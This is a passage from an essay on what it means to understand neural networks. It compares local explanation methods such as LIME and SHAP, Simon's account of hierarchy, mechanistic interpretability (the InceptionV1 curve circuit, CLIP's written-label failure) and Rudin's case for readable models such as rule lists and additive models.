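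Páez also rejects the view of Erasmus and colleagues that a network's weights and input explain its output. One of his reasons is that many settings of the weights perform equally well, so nobody can verify which of them produced the output. This seems wrong, because although the training data may not single out one setting, the computer that runs the model stores a particular one, and anyone who has the model can read it. Páez is more convincing when he says that people could not interpret the weights in terms of the original inputs even if they saw all of them. He prefers the term "understandable AI", and would judge understanding by a person's success in using the system and accept descriptions that are only "true enough".

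The appeal to single events supports understanding-why at most. People may want and accept an explanation of one decision even if they learn nothing from it about other decisions.

### Idealisation or deception

Fleisher also argues that a description can give understanding without being strictly true. He is replying to what he calls the *rationalization objection*. Critics such as Babic and colleagues hold that LIME provides only "ersatz understanding", because its linear model computes a different function from the network and sometimes makes different predictions. Fleisher accepts both facts but denies that the conclusion follows, because scientists also learn from deliberately inaccurate models.

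The ideal gas law, for instance, treats molecules as though they did not interact. Another of Fleisher's examples is a model of vampire bats, which feed other bats whose hunt was unsuccessful. The model explains how this behaviour could evolve by showing that bats that return favours do better in the long run. It assumes an infinite population and asexual reproduction.

Fleisher identifies three benefits of such idealisations and finds all three in LIME. Its linear model is simple enough to follow. It greys out the parts of an image that received no weight, which signals that they made no important difference. And because it considers only small changes, it picks out one of the very many patterns in a network, often the one that matters to an applicant, who can make small changes more easily than large ones. Fleisher regards these benefits as fallible evidence that a falsehood is an idealisation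 and not just a mistake, evidence that should be weighed alongside ordinary virtues such as accurate prediction.

Sullivan (2024), in *SIDEs*, replies that Fleisher shows only that these methods are meant to idealise, not that they succeed. Her example of a failed idealisation is a Dutch model of nitrogen pollution. To reduce computation, the modellers let nitrogen from roads spread only five kilometres, while nitrogen from farms travelled much further. The model therefore attributed a disproportionate share of the pollution to farms.

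Sullivan sets four conditions for a successful explanation. Its purpose must suit its setting, and the justification for how it simplifies must fit that purpose. The explanation must also pass a test that reflects this justification, and users must be able to recognise its limits.

For the test, Sullivan draws on Michael Strevens's view that a good idealisation distorts only factors that make no difference. The gas law meets this standard at low pressure and high temperature, because the terms that a more exact equation adds for molecular interactions become vanishingly small. She formulates two main tests for a simplified model e of a black-box model b:

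- *Map*: e and b give the same output for every case.
- *Elimination*: removing inputs that e treats as irrelevant leaves b's output unchanged.

A weaker version of either test requires it to hold only with a probability above some threshold.

LIME and SHAP do badly on this evidence. Sullivan cites a comparison in which the best method only approached 85% agreement with the original model, and LIME often scored lower. She knows of no experiment that tests elimination, but Slack and colleagues produced LIME and SHAP explanations that hid the input that mattered most to a classifier. Single flips fail the elimination test even for OR at 1111, where each input looks irrelevant because flipping it alone doesn't change the output, although setting all four to 0 does.

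A defender of Fleisher could say the map test is too strict. The gas law would also fail it, because physicists need a different equation at high pressure. It seems fairer to require a local explanation to match the model only near the case it explains. An analyst can check this by comparing the two on new cases nearby.

The bat model raises a different problem for Sullivan's tests. Population size and sexual reproduction make a difference to which traits spread, and Fleisher says modellers set them aside for that reason, to isolate the effect of returning favours. If this is a good idealisation, Strevens's standard is too narrow. Sullivan adopts that standard only as a working hypothesis, and accepts that explainable AI may need a different one.

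These replies help less with the explanations applicants actually receive. Physicists know roughly where the gas law stops working, but an applicant given a list of important inputs usually has no idea where that list stops being accurate. Tekkesinoglu (2026), in *When Explanations Deceive*, likewise argues that explanations can deceive unintentionally, partly because of technical limitations and human biases. Fleisher concedes that LIME and SHAP often disagree about the same output and that successful uses may be rare at present. He claims only that success is possible in principle, which Sullivan's criticisms don't rule out.

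The comparison with the gas law also makes local methods seem more general than they are. The law holds for many gases over a wide range of conditions, but LIME's coefficients hold only near one case. Fleisher's argument therefore supports understanding-why, as he intends. It would support understanding of the mapping only if the simplified model stayed accurate over a wide range of inputs.

### Recourse and Article 86

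A rejected applicant may care more about getting the loan than about understanding. *Recourse* consists of feasible actions that would reverse a decision, such as paying off debt. Sullivan classes it as an ethical purpose, separate from understanding the model. If an applicant's age counted heavily against her, an explanation of the decision should mention it, but advice on what to do next can leave it out. She can also follow good advice while knowing almost nothing about the model.

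Sensitivities may even mislead people who act on them. An analyst can raise the income in an application and leave the other inputs unchanged, but an applicant who raises her income by changing jobs also shortens her time with her current employer, which may count against her. Hitchcock and Woodward describe a similar problem with the plant. Watering it with a high-pressure hose may damage it, so that it does not reach the height the equation predicts.

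Karimi (2026), in *Position*, argues that explainable AI requires a causal model of the relevant system, and cites earlier work that builds causal relationships into counterfactual explanations so that people can act on the explanations. He offers a proof that the true causal model is necessary and sufficient for accurate and complete answers, but he defines such answers as those that match the true causal model, so the proof depends heavily on the definition. Karimi also classes a question about reversing a loan rejection as a question about a decision, not about how the model turns inputs into outputs. This is reasonable, because recourse needs only enough information about the model to change one result.

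European law also recognises a demand for explanations of single decisions. Article 86 of the European Union's *Artificial intelligence act* (2024) applies to decisions based on the output of most of the high-risk systems listed in the Act's Annex III. If such a decision has legal or similarly significant effects on a person, and she considers it harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights, she has a right to clear and meaningful explanations of the system's role and of "the main elements of the decision taken". The organisation that used the system must provide them. According to Leaseurope's *New application dates for high-risk AI system rules* (2026), systems that evaluate people's creditworthiness count as high-risk, so the right could cover a rejected loan applicant.

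It is unclear whether she can use this right yet. *EU AI Act Article 86*, a guide for organisations that use AI systems, gives its starting date as 2 August 2026, when the Act became generally applicable. A few days earlier, the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) came into force and postponed the obligations for high-risk systems. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026), the postponement covers Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III, which will apply to Annex III systems from 2 December 2027. Article 86 is in Chapter IX, so it appears to have applied since August 2026. However, it covers only high-risk systems, and the rules for classifying systems as high-risk are in the postponed sections.

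The wording of Article 86 fits understanding-why, because a lender can state the main elements of one decision without describing how its model treats other applicants. A list of sensitivities would probably not be enough, because the applicant can also ask what role the system played, such as whether a loan officer could overrule it. Experiments are also needed to find out whether explanations help the people who receive them, since a legal right to explanations doesn't show that they do.

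Fleisher thinks lenders owe applicants true reasons. If a lender says it rejected an applicant because of her low income, her low income must have caused the rejection. This limits his defence of idealisation. A linear explanation may simplify the effect of her income, but it must not attribute the rejection to her income if something else caused it.

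## The case that understanding needs building blocks

Many researchers think that sensitivities cannot make a complex mapping intelligible, however many an analyst collects, because people can only grasp such a mapping in parts. They argue that there are far too many possible inputs for anyone to check the outputs case by case. Even a complete record of the outputs would not help, because a person can think about only a few things at once. She can grasp the mapping only if it splits into parts that she can understand separately and then put back together. If a part is still too complex, it has to split again. The result is a *hierarchical decomposition*, an account of parts made of smaller parts in which one can describe each level without the full detail of the level below.

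### Twenty inputs and nineteen gates

Splitting a function into parts can make its description much shorter. A yes-or-no function of 20 bits has a table with 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 entries, each of one bit. Suppose the function is also a tree of *gates*, each of which takes two bits and returns one. The lowest gates combine inputs, higher gates combine the results, and the top gate gives the output. Each gate reduces the number of bits by one, so getting from 20 bits to one takes 19 gates. A gate's table has four entries, so 19 × 4 = 76 bits describe the function once the wiring is fixed. Specifying the wiring takes about 73 more bits, because there are about 8.2 × 10²¹ ways to arrange 20 inputs in such a tree.

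OR and parity both have this form. Each gate in a parity tree outputs 1 if its two bits differ, while each gate in an OR tree outputs 1 unless both bits are 0. We can tell the two functions apart from the truth table of any one gate, but not by flipping single inputs at the all-zero case.

The tree also suits human memory. In 1956, the psychologist George Miller estimated that people can hold about seven items in mind, and later estimates are closer to four. Graeme Halford and colleagues (2005) asked people to interpret graphs in which several variables interacted. They did worse with four variables than with three, and no better than chance with five. Each gate has only two inputs, and someone who knows what a gate does can treat it as a single item when she thinks about the gate above it. To find out what happens when one input changes, she only has to follow the gates between that input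 and the top, at most five in a balanced tree.

### Simon on hierarchy

The general form of this argument goes back at least to Simon's *The Architecture of Complexity* (1962). Simon calls a system hierarchic if it consists of subsystems that have subsystems of their own, down to some lowest level. For example, organs consist of tissues, which consist of cells, and a book has chapters, paragraphs and sentences.

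He uses a parable about two watchmakers to explain why such systems are common. Both make watches with about 1,000 parts, and customers often interrupt them by phone. When Tempus puts down an unfinished watch to answer, it falls to pieces. Hora makes stable groups of ten parts, joins ten groups into a larger group, and joins ten of those into a watch, so he loses only the group he is working on when the phone rings. Suppose there is a one in 100 chance of an interruption each time either man adds a part. Tempus then finishes a watch in only 44 of every million attempts. Hora needs 111 assemblies per watch (100 small groups, ten larger ones and the watch itself), but about nine in ten of his attempts at each assembly succeed.

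Simon estimated that a watch would take Tempus about 4,000 times as long as Hora. An exact calculation of the expected number of steps gives about 2,000. The difference arises because Simon assumed that each of Hora's attempts uses five parts, although most attempts reach the full ten.

This parable is about how complex things come to exist, not how people understand them. Simon concluded that hierarchies are common in nature because they are the complex forms that have had time to evolve. It is unclear whether this reasoning applies to a neural network, since training usually adjusts all the weights together rather than assembling finished pieces.

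Another of Simon's examples is closer to the problem of understanding. A safe has ten dials with 100 settings each, so a burglar who tries combinations blindly needs about 50 billion billion attempts on average. If the safe is defective and each dial clicks at its correct setting, he needs only about 50 attempts per dial, or 500 in total, because he can solve each dial separately and the attempts add up instead of multiplying. Changing one input at a time works perfectly here because each dial's click does not depend on the other dials, but on a safe without the defect, changing one dial almost never has a visible effect.

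Few real systems separate as cleanly as the clicking dials, but many are *nearly decomposable*, which means that interactions are strong within subsystems and weak between them. Simon imagines a building with perfectly insulated outer walls. The walls between rooms insulate fairly well, and thin partitions divide each room into cubicles. At first every cubicle has a different temperature. After a few hours, the temperature within each room is nearly uniform, but the rooms still differ. After several days, the temperature is almost uniform throughout the building. Someone interested in the first few hours can study one room and ignore the rest. For the following days, one thermometer per room is enough, because by then a room affects the others only through its overall temperature.

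Simon thought that this is a large part of why people can understand complex systems. He wrote that complex systems without a hierarchy "may to a considerable extent escape our observation and our understanding", because analysing them would require more memory and computation than people have. He left open whether people understand the world because it is hierarchic, or whether it only appears hierarchic because they fail to notice whatever is not. The second possibility matters for research on neural networks, because if researchers notice only what splits into parts, finding some parts in a network is weak evidence that the rest of it splits too.

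Simon's account also allows for understanding without parts. He argues that redundancy makes a short description possible, and that hierarchy is only one source of redundancy. He shows an eight-by-eight array of letters made from repeated blocks, and describes it block by block in 35 symbols instead of 64. But he also gives the sequence 1, 3, 5, 7, 9, 11, whose simplest description is that each number is two more than the last. The one-sentence rule for parity, that every flip changes the output, is of this second kind and makes no reference to gates.

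### Decomposition, localisation and variables

If nobody designed a system, its parts have to be discovered. In *Discovering Complexity* (1993), William Bechtel and Robert Richardson studied how biologists do this and named two strategies. *Decomposition* breaks what a system does into simpler sub-functions, and often breaks those down again. *Localisation* assigns a sub-function to a part of the system that may carry it out. With a calculator, for instance, decomposition might reduce multiplication to repeated addition, and localisation would look for the circuit that adds.

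Either strategy can fail, because a sub-function may be spread over the whole system and one component may serve several sub-functions. *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability* (Kästner and Crook, 2024) recommends both strategies to AI researchers, along with *recomposition*, which means rebuilding the system from its supposed parts. Recomposition checks the analysis, because a system rebuilt from the wrong parts will probably behave differently from the original.

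Olah (2022), in *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases*, applies the argument to neural networks. The volume of the input space grows exponentially with the number of inputs. This *curse of dimensionality* is usually discussed as an obstacle to learning a function from data, but Olah points out that it is also an obstacle to understanding the function afterwards. Saliency maps avoid the problem by examining the function only near one input. Olah prefers the approach of programmers, who can understand a program with an astronomical number of possible inputs because they read its code, whose length does not grow exponentially with the number of inputs. A network's weights are also a finite description of what it does.

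Olah argues that even realistic inputs vary in far too many ways, since any object could enter a photograph from any side. This answers the objection that only realistic inputs matter and that they are a tiny part of the input space, an idea he once found attractive.

Someone can have a model's weights without understanding them, as the mammogram classifier of Erasmus and colleagues illustrates. Olah compares the weights to a compiled program, which no longer contains the names of its variables. A reader learns very little from the line y = x + 5 unless she knows what x and y stand for. A weight specifies how strongly one *activation*, the number that a unit in the network outputs, affects a later one. Similarly, the reader has to know what both activations represent to understand the weight.

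A layer may have thousands of activations, so the curse of dimensionality returns inside the network. Programmers who reverse-engineer software can cope with a computer's memory because it divides into variables that they can interpret separately. Olah concludes that researchers must also divide a network's activations into pieces that they can understand independently. These pieces are the network's learned features. They would be easy to find if each corresponded to one neuron, but Olah acknowledges that many neurons do not have a single meaning.

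He considers such variables more important than modules. A program written as one enormous function is hard to understand, but he finds the thought of a program whose memory doesn't divide into meaningful variables "terrifying". He also warns that people who want a short explanation will be disappointed, because a large network should be at least as hard to reverse-engineer as a large program. On this view, someone could understand a network the way programmers understand an operating system, by being able to work out any part when needed without ever having the whole in mind.

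The comparison with software assumes, however, that a trained network has something like variables. People who reverse-engineer a program know that it has variables because another person wrote it using them, but nobody put variables into a trained network. Olah notes that most networks apply a simple nonlinear function to each neuron separately, which encourages features to line up with neurons. This is a reason to look for features in single neurons, but it does not show that a network's activations divide into features at all.

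### Most functions have no parts

A simple count shows how much the argument assumes. Even with every possible wiring allowed, a tree of two-input gates on 20 bits takes only about 149 bits to specify, so such trees can compute at most about 2¹⁴⁹ functions. There are 2¹⁰⁴⁸⁵⁷⁶ functions on 20 bits, so a function chosen at random almost certainly can't be computed by such a tree.

Allowing more complicated circuits makes little difference. An argument that goes back to Claude Shannon shows that nearly all functions of n bits need at least about 2ⁿ/n two-input gates, even if a gate's result can feed into several others. For 20 bits, that is about 52,000 gates. Simon similarly described nearly decomposable systems as "vanishingly few" among all those one could think of, though common in nature.

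Even some simple functions are not trees of two-input gates. Suppose three people vote and the majority wins. One gate would have to combine two of the votes, and another would combine its result with the third. But the first two voters may both say yes, both say no, or disagree, and the third vote matters only if they disagree. The first gate outputs a single bit, which cannot distinguish these three cases.

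Majority voting is nevertheless easy to understand. One counts the yes votes and checks whether there are at least two. This is also a decomposition, but its first part outputs a number instead of a bit. Whether a function splits into manageable parts therefore depends on what one accepts as a part, and a search that allows only one kind of part may miss a good decomposition.

So not every mapping has a useful hierarchy, and saying that a particular one does is an assumption. Tomaso Poggio and colleagues argue that the assumption is reasonable for the functions that people want networks to learn. They call a function *compositionally sparse* if it can be built from functions that each depend on only a few variables, as with the tree of gates. In a 2017 review, they compared shallow networks, which have one hidden layer, with deep networks whose connections match the structure of the function.

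Suppose a network must approximate a smooth function of n inputs with an error of at most ε. The number of units a shallow network may need grows like ε^(−n/m), where m measures the function's smoothness. If the function is a tree of two-input functions, a deep network with the same tree structure needs only about (n − 1) × ε^(−2/m) units. For 20 inputs, m = 2 and an error of 0.1, these formulas give 10 billion units for the shallow network and 190 for the deep one, ignoring constant factors. On this account, deep networks succeed at tasks with many inputs because those tasks are compositionally sparse.

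Poggio and colleagues later gave a more general reason to expect this structure. If a computer can evaluate a function in a number of steps that grows only polynomially with input size, the function is compositionally sparse, because each step involves only a few variables.

This result covers practically any trained model, since running one consists of a long series of additions, multiplications and other small operations. It therefore gives little help with intelligibility, because it guarantees that the parts are small but not that they are few or that each has a function worth stating. A cryptographic hash function, which scrambles a message into a short code, consists of simple, published steps, yet no one can say how changing a letter of the message will change the code without running the function. The result also does not show that a network trained on a compositionally sparse task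 has learned the task's own parts. The work of Poggio and colleagues is better evidence about why deep networks can learn than about whether people can follow what they have learned.

### Lesions in a microprocessor

People can also know all the smallest parts of a system without understanding it. Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, applied standard neuroscience methods to a simulation of the MOS 6502, a chip used in early home computers. They had a complete wiring diagram of its 3,510 transistors and could record or change any of them while the chip ran *Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* or *Pitfall*.

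One of these methods was the *lesion study*, in which a neuroscientist looks at what an animal can no longer do after losing part of its brain. Jonas and Kording forced one transistor at a time to stay on and checked whether the chip still drew the first frame of each game.

| Games that no longer drew a first frame | Number of transistors |
|---|---|
| All three | 1,560 |
| Two | 200 |
| One | 186 |
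| None | 1,565 |

(The published counts add up to 3,511, one more than the number of transistors.)

The chip's transistors carry out simple functions such as addition and are not specific to any game. Jonas and Kording therefore call it "grossly misleading" to conclude from these results that the chip contains *Donkey Kong* transistors and *Space Invaders* transistors. Another method had a similar problem. The activity of some transistors closely tracked the brightness of the latest pixel on the screen, but the five examples that Jonas and Kording examined had no direct role in setting it.

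Engineering students understand the chip in terms that don't appear in the lesion counts. They learn that it fetches an instruction from memory, decodes it, and then either changes its internal state or sends something to the outside world. Its arithmetic unit contains an adder, which is made of one-bit adders, which are made of gates, which are made of transistors. At each level, a student can say what a part does without mentioning individual transistors.

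Brown (2014), in *The tale of the neuroscientists and the computer*, had made the same point with an invented example. A neuropsychologist studies computers that have been hit with a hammer and finds that all those with faulty displays have damaged video cards. She learns that the display needs the video card, but not how the card works.

A lesion resembles a local sensitivity because it changes one thing at a time and records the effect on a particular output. But it changes a component of the system instead of an input, so the study bears on attribution methods only by analogy. Both methods can miss redundancy. Some of the 1,565 transistors whose lesions had no effect might back each other up, as the inputs to OR do at 1111, where flipping any single input leaves the output unchanged.

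Jonas and Kording think their lesions would have revealed far more if they had also controlled the code, for instance by making the chip repeat a single arithmetic operation. They also say that someone who knew that processors contain adders could have searched for one. Their experiment lacked well-chosen cases and a hypothesis about the parts. With both, a lesion might have been a useful test, so the study is not evidence against one-at-a-time changes in general.

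### The curve circuit in InceptionV1

The curve detectors of InceptionV1, an image classifier with about 10,000 neurons, are a more encouraging case. These neurons respond to curves at particular orientations. In *Curve Circuits*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021) reverse-engineered how the network computes these responses from the pixels. The circuit runs through five early layers and has more than 50,000 parameters, but it takes only a few sentences to describe. Neurons near the input act as *Gabor filters*, which respond to edges at a certain angle. Later neurons combine these into rough line detectors, and then into detectors for lines and simple curves, which the curve detectors combine in turn. This works because a curve is roughly a row of short lines, each at a slightly different angle.

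Kästner and Crook describe how researchers reached this account. The researchers generated the image that most excited each neuron, and used these images to sort the neurons into families such as lines, curves and colour contrasts. They then traced the connections from the curve detectors back to the input. To rule out the possibility that the neurons responded only to particular curved objects, the researchers showed the network artificial curves. The responses did not depend on colour or on whether the shape was filled in.

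Finally, one of the researchers tried recomposition, setting the weights of a new network by hand according to the account of how the circuit worked. The artificial curve detectors responded much like the natural ones over a range of sizes and orientations. Kästner and Crook regard this as a severe test, because a network built from a wrong account would probably not have behaved so similarly.

The circuit has such a short description because it is highly redundant, as Simon's analysis would suggest. Many of its neurons detect the same shape at different angles, so one sentence can describe a family of them. This is good evidence that a person can sometimes understand tens of thousands of learned parameters accurately enough to replace them.

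The account is only approximate, though. The artificial detectors handled colour and texture less well than the originals. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) applied a newer method to the same layers and found interpretable features in neurons that had previously seemed uninterpretable, so the earlier survey of the parts was incomplete.

The circuit was also a favourable choice because curve detectors are only a few layers from the input, which makes them easier to trace. The companion article *Curve Detectors* acknowledges that not every neuron is meaningful. Detecting curves is also an intermediate step. Someone who understands the curve circuit still can't say whether InceptionV1 will label a photograph as a teapot or a vase without a similar account of the later layers and how they use curves. The example also leaves open whether today's much larger models contain parts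 like curve detectors.

### A written label on an apple

Kästner and Crook use CLIP to show what attributions leave out. CLIP is an image model that learned from the internet which text goes with which picture. Researchers found that they could fool it by sticking a written label on an object. For example, it classified an apple with the label "phone" as a phone.

If an attribution highlights the label, it correctly identifies what this output depended on. But Kästner and Crook point out that it doesn't explain why CLIP relied on the label and not on the apple. Researchers found the explanation inside the network, in neurons that respond both to pictures of a thing and to written words for it. Later layers that rely on such a neuron may be unable to tell a phone from the word "phone". This finding also gives a reason to expect the same failure with other words and objects.

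However, people might also have found the general rule without looking inside the model. Someone who saw that the attribution highlighted the label could remove the label, watch the output change back to "apple", and then try a few more labels on a few more objects. The neurons add a reason to believe that the rule also holds for objects and labels nobody has tried, which a few successful tests alone cannot provide.

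### Holistic and global explanation

Kästner and Crook draw on these cases to criticise what they call the *divide-and-conquer strategy* in explainable AI. The strategy is to develop many explanation methods and choose one to suit each situation, such as LIME for comparing two classifiers, or a counterfactual explanation for a rejected applicant. The name doesn't refer to dividing up a model. They accept that the strategy gives people useful knowledge of narrow aspects of a model, but deny that it shows how the model works as a whole. They think people need to know this to anticipate the model's behaviour in new situations, and so to use it safely. No one can test an airport weapons scanner on every possible bag, for example.

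They propose mechanistic interpretability instead, and think researchers should study a complex network as biologists study an organism. The approach may use the same methods as other research, but it differs in combining several of them in a systematic search for the network's parts and revising hypotheses along the way. Neuroscientists are in a similar position with EEG, which measures the brain's electrical activity but reveals nothing about its structure.

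Kästner and Crook want *holistic* understanding, which they distinguish from *global* understanding. A partial dependence plot, which shows how a model's average output changes as one input varies, is global because it concerns more than one output. But it doesn't show how the model is organised internally. A holistic explanation describes that entire organisation, including what the parts do and how they work together to produce the outputs. Sobol indices would also be global without being holistic. Kästner and Crook concede that an ideal global method could provide a holistic explanation, but they know of none that comes close.

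The distinction affects whether large numbers of sensitivities could ever be enough for understanding. In a preprint of the paper, Kästner and Crook said that even many outputs of explanation methods would not reveal how a model turns inputs into outputs. The full set of sensitivities and one output determine a mapping on bits, but not how the model computes it. Similarly, x² − y² has the same sensitivities whether a network subtracts y² from x² or multiplies x + y by x − y. If understanding has to be holistic, no number of sensitivities to inputs can provide it.

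But intelligibility, in the sense of being able to reason about new cases, may not require holistic understanding. Because our memory is limited, we have reason to want the mapping described in manageable pieces, but those pieces need not match anything inside the model. Someone who thinks of x² − y² as one square minus another will predict the outputs correctly even if the network multiplies x + y by x − y. Kästner and Crook therefore need a further argument for looking for parts inside the network. One possible reason is that, for a large model, there may be no other way to find a good description. Another is that a description based on a few thousand outputs could be wrong about the next one, whereas a correct account of the computation applies to every input. The engineers Zhou and Danks describe have a further reason, because they want to change the model.

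Kästner and Crook admit that their approach may take much more work than the methods it is meant to supplement. The extra work is worthwhile only if a trained network has an organisation that people can describe briefly. In later work with Timothy Lillicrap, Kording came to doubt that trained networks have one.

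## The case for understanding the training, or building readable models, instead

A few screens of code can define and train an image classifier, and students learn to understand all of that code. Training then produces millions of weights. Lillicrap and Kording (2019) point out in *What does it mean to understand a neural network* that anyone with the network can read every weight and measure every activation. Yet they knew nobody who felt able to say how the network tells a cat from a dog. They conclude that, for now, the code is the part people can understand.

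Others, most prominently the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, would avoid the problem by training only models that people can read. Advocates of both positions accept that local sensitivities do not explain a complex mapping, and doubt that searching a trained network for parts is the best remedy.

### Tic-tac-toe, Go and balloons

Lillicrap and Kording hold that meaningful understanding has so far always required a compact description. Tic-tac-toe has 255,168 possible games, but a player who follows three rules never loses. Nobody knows a compact way to evaluate a position in Go. Instruction books contain many rules, and a player who has learned any small set of them can still improve a lot by learning the rest. The number of possible games also makes any single fact nearly useless. If a game lasts 800 moves with 100 reasonable options at each, there are 10¹⁶⁰⁰ games, and a fact that rules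 out half of them leaves 5 × 10¹⁵⁹⁹.

The number of games is weak evidence by itself, though. In Nim, players take turns removing any number of counters from one heap, and whoever takes the last counter wins. With enough heaps, Nim also has more than 10¹⁶⁰⁰ games, but its perfect strategy can be stated in one sentence. The player writes the heap sizes in binary and leaves an even number of ones in every column, which is the parity function again. The better evidence about Go is that people have studied it for centuries without finding a perfect strategy that can be stated so briefly.

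Lillicrap and Kording think most of what people and networks learn is more like Go, because the world has no short description. Adults know that balloons are made of rubber or foil, that children and clowns often hold them, and that they are red in a famous song. No principle generates these facts. People know similar facts about roughly 30,000 categories of objects, perhaps megabytes per category. A network that performs as well as people must store much of this information, so it can't have a short description either. Attempts to shrink networks fit this view. Researchers could not readily compress classifiers trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, below about 100,000 free parameters, and even the compressed versions were unreadable.

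The network's architecture, its training objective and the rule that updates its weights can still be described compactly. Lillicrap and Kording likewise argue that neuroscientists should ask how the brain learns to work before asking how it works.

### Gases and brains

Many neuroscientists hope for a description at a middle level, often by analogy with physics. Nobody can list the state of every atom in a gas, but temperature and pressure are enough to predict and control the gas accurately. Perhaps a few variables could likewise summarise a brain or a network.

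Lillicrap and Kording reply that the atoms in a gas are interchangeable and have short memories, whereas each brain cell may be unique, with a memory that effectively goes back to the animal's birth. Averaging over such cells would discard the differences that store what the animal has learned. They add that a compact middle-level model could not work in a domain whose environment has no compact description, because it would have nowhere to store the facts about balloons.

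This second reason relies on a demanding standard, under which the description must perform the task. De Regt's example of a canister of gas suggests a lower one, since a physicist who knows that heating raises the pressure can reason about new cases even if she can't describe the gas well enough to rebuild it. Lillicrap and Kording allow that an inexact model of how people move their eyes might be useful in practice. They don't show that inexact descriptions of harder tasks would be useless to someone who only wants to predict roughly what a network will do.

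### From the whole to its parts

Their argument is about a network as a whole. It would also follow that no part of the network has a short account if the network were strictly incompressible, meaning that no description of it is shorter than the network itself. Suppose a string of a million bits contained a stretch of 1,000 bits that someone could describe in 100. Giving the stretch's position and length would take about 30 more bits, so this description would shorten the whole string by about 870 bits. A strictly incompressible string therefore has no such stretch.

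Trained networks can be compressed in this sense. AlexNet, an image classifier, has about 60 million parameters, so cutting it to 100,000 would be a large reduction. Lillicrap and Kording mean that even the shortest description is far too long for a person, but a long description can be made up of short, readable parts.

A long description can also have a short organising principle. For example, a function might treat ten input bits as an address and return whichever of 1,024 stored bits is at that address. If someone set the stored bits by tossing a coin, the function almost certainly has no description much shorter than 1,024 bits. But one sentence explains how it works, and anyone with the stored bits can find any output and explain why the function gives it. Olah compares this kind of understanding to a programmer's grasp of an operating system. Lillicrap and Kording themselves hope that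 the way a brain converts data into computation may be understandable even if the data are not.

Work since 2019 has partly answered whether trained networks are organised so helpfully. The curve circuit has a short description, although it belongs to a network trained on ImageNet. Researchers have also recovered complete algorithms from some small trained networks. Lillicrap and Kording said that a useful "intermediate language" for networks would let people write a powerful network without training it, and the hand-set curve detectors are a small example of this. So at least some parts of a network can be compressed, even if the whole cannot. The claim that the whole is incompressible has held up better, since nobody has written out an entire image classifier or language model in this way. Lillicrap and Kording left open whether someone would eventually do so or prove it impossible.

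### What the training explains

Knowing the recipe is not enough to predict what a trained model will do. The same code will learn OR from one table of examples and parity from another, so someone who has only the code can't say how the output changes when two bits switch to 1. That person fails Weld and Bansal's what-if test for the model but can answer other what-if questions, such as how a different objective or a larger network would change what training produces. These are questions for the engineers Zhou and Danks describe. Lillicrap and Kording thought in 2019 that engineers had learned too little from perturbing and visualising networks to improve performance, whereas knowledge of the recipe routinely helps them do so.

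Knowing something about the training data helps more with understanding the mapping itself. The classifier that Ribeiro and colleagues examined treated "Posting" as a sign of atheism because the word was far more common in the training posts about atheism. Anyone who knew this could have predicted the fault before computing any explanations. Lillicrap and Kording are right that nobody can take in a whole training set, but people can learn one regularity in it and pass it on. It is still hard to know in advance which of the countless regularities the network will pick up.

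### Rudin's argument

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019), Rudin argues that organisations should not use a black box for decisions such as bail and then add an explanation. Her first reason, which Páez also gives, is that a simplified stand-in for the black box is always wrong somewhere. If the stand-in agrees with the original in 90% of cases, it misdescribes the original in the other 10%, and the person affected can't tell whether her case is one of them.

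Her second reason is that the black box may be unnecessary. American courts have used COMPAS, a proprietary score based on more than 100 pieces of information, to estimate whether a defendant will be arrested again. Rudin and her colleagues had an algorithm search for a short list of rules instead. It predicts an arrest within two years if the person is

- a man aged 18 to 20,
- aged 21 to 23 with two or three earlier offences, or
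- of any age with more than three earlier offences,

and otherwise predicts no arrest. Rudin reports that this list is about as accurate as COMPAS. Anyone who reads it knows the entire mapping, and a defendant can check whether the court has counted her offences correctly. (The list can still be unfair. Being readable only makes the unfairness easier to see.)

Rudin also expects such models to exist because many different functions usually fit a dataset about equally well, and the more there are, the more likely it is that one of them is readable. This is plausible for noisy data such as arrest records, where no model predicts very accurately. The argument is weaker when few functions fit the data. For example, only one function fits a complete, noiseless table of outputs for every 20-bit input, and most functions on 20 bits are unreadable.

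### Additive models

A short list of rules can't easily express a risk that rises gradually with age. Weld and Bansal recommend a more flexible kind of readable model, the generalised additive model with pairwise terms, or GA²M:

y = β₀ + Σⱼ fⱼ(xⱼ) + Σᵢ≠ⱼ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ)

Here β₀ is a constant, each fⱼ is a curve that depends on one input, and each fᵢⱼ depends on two. When the model predicts a yes-or-no outcome, y is the logarithm of the odds.

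A person can read such a model because she can look at every term. Each fⱼ is a line graph and each fᵢⱼ is a heat map, and the prediction is the sum of the values she reads off them. If the model has no pairwise terms, changing an input from one given value to another has the same effect on y for every patient. Pairwise terms let that effect depend on other inputs, but only through heat maps that she can inspect one at a time.

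Weld and Bansal describe a model of this kind, with 56 terms, that Rich Caruana and colleagues trained to predict whether a patient would die of pneumonia. In its graph for age, the risk is flat for the young, climbs steeply after 67, jumps at 86 and drops after 100. Another graph shows that a history of asthma lowers the predicted risk, which doctors would find hard to believe. Caruana and colleagues concluded that asthma patients in the data had done well because they received prompt, aggressive treatment. The model might therefore have dangerously underestimated the risk for an asthmatic who had not yet been treated. A local explanation for one asthmatic patient could have raised the same suspicion, but the graph shows that the error affects every asthmatic, and a doctor can remove it by setting the asthma term to zero.

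Restricting a model to pairs limits which functions it can represent, as the variance table for the four-bit functions shows. The best sum of terms with one or two bits explains two-thirds (10/15) of OR's variance. For parity, the best such sum is a constant 1/2, which explains none of the variance. If the sum only has to fall on the correct side of a threshold, the model can represent OR but still not parity. Given the number of ones as an additional input, a model can represent either function with a single curve.

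So an additive model's usefulness depends on its inputs. Weld and Bansal report that Caruana and colleagues found GA²Ms competitive with random forests and neural networks when there is a moderate number of inputs with clear meanings. Rudin makes a similar claim about structured data with meaningful inputs. Neither claim covers photographs, where a person learns nothing from a curve for one pixel's brightness because a cat can appear anywhere in the picture. Weld and Bansal also warn that people can't ask sensible what-if questions about terms they don't understand, and that too many terms would overwhelm them. With 1,000 inputs, there are 499,500 possible pairs.

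### Explanations inside the prediction

Two projects from 2026 try to extend readable models to images and text. The first, by Lobet and Chiaromonte (2026), in *Aligned explanations in neural networks*, requires that an explanation be the thing from which the model constructs its prediction. Their networks, called PiNets, produce a separate linear model for each case:

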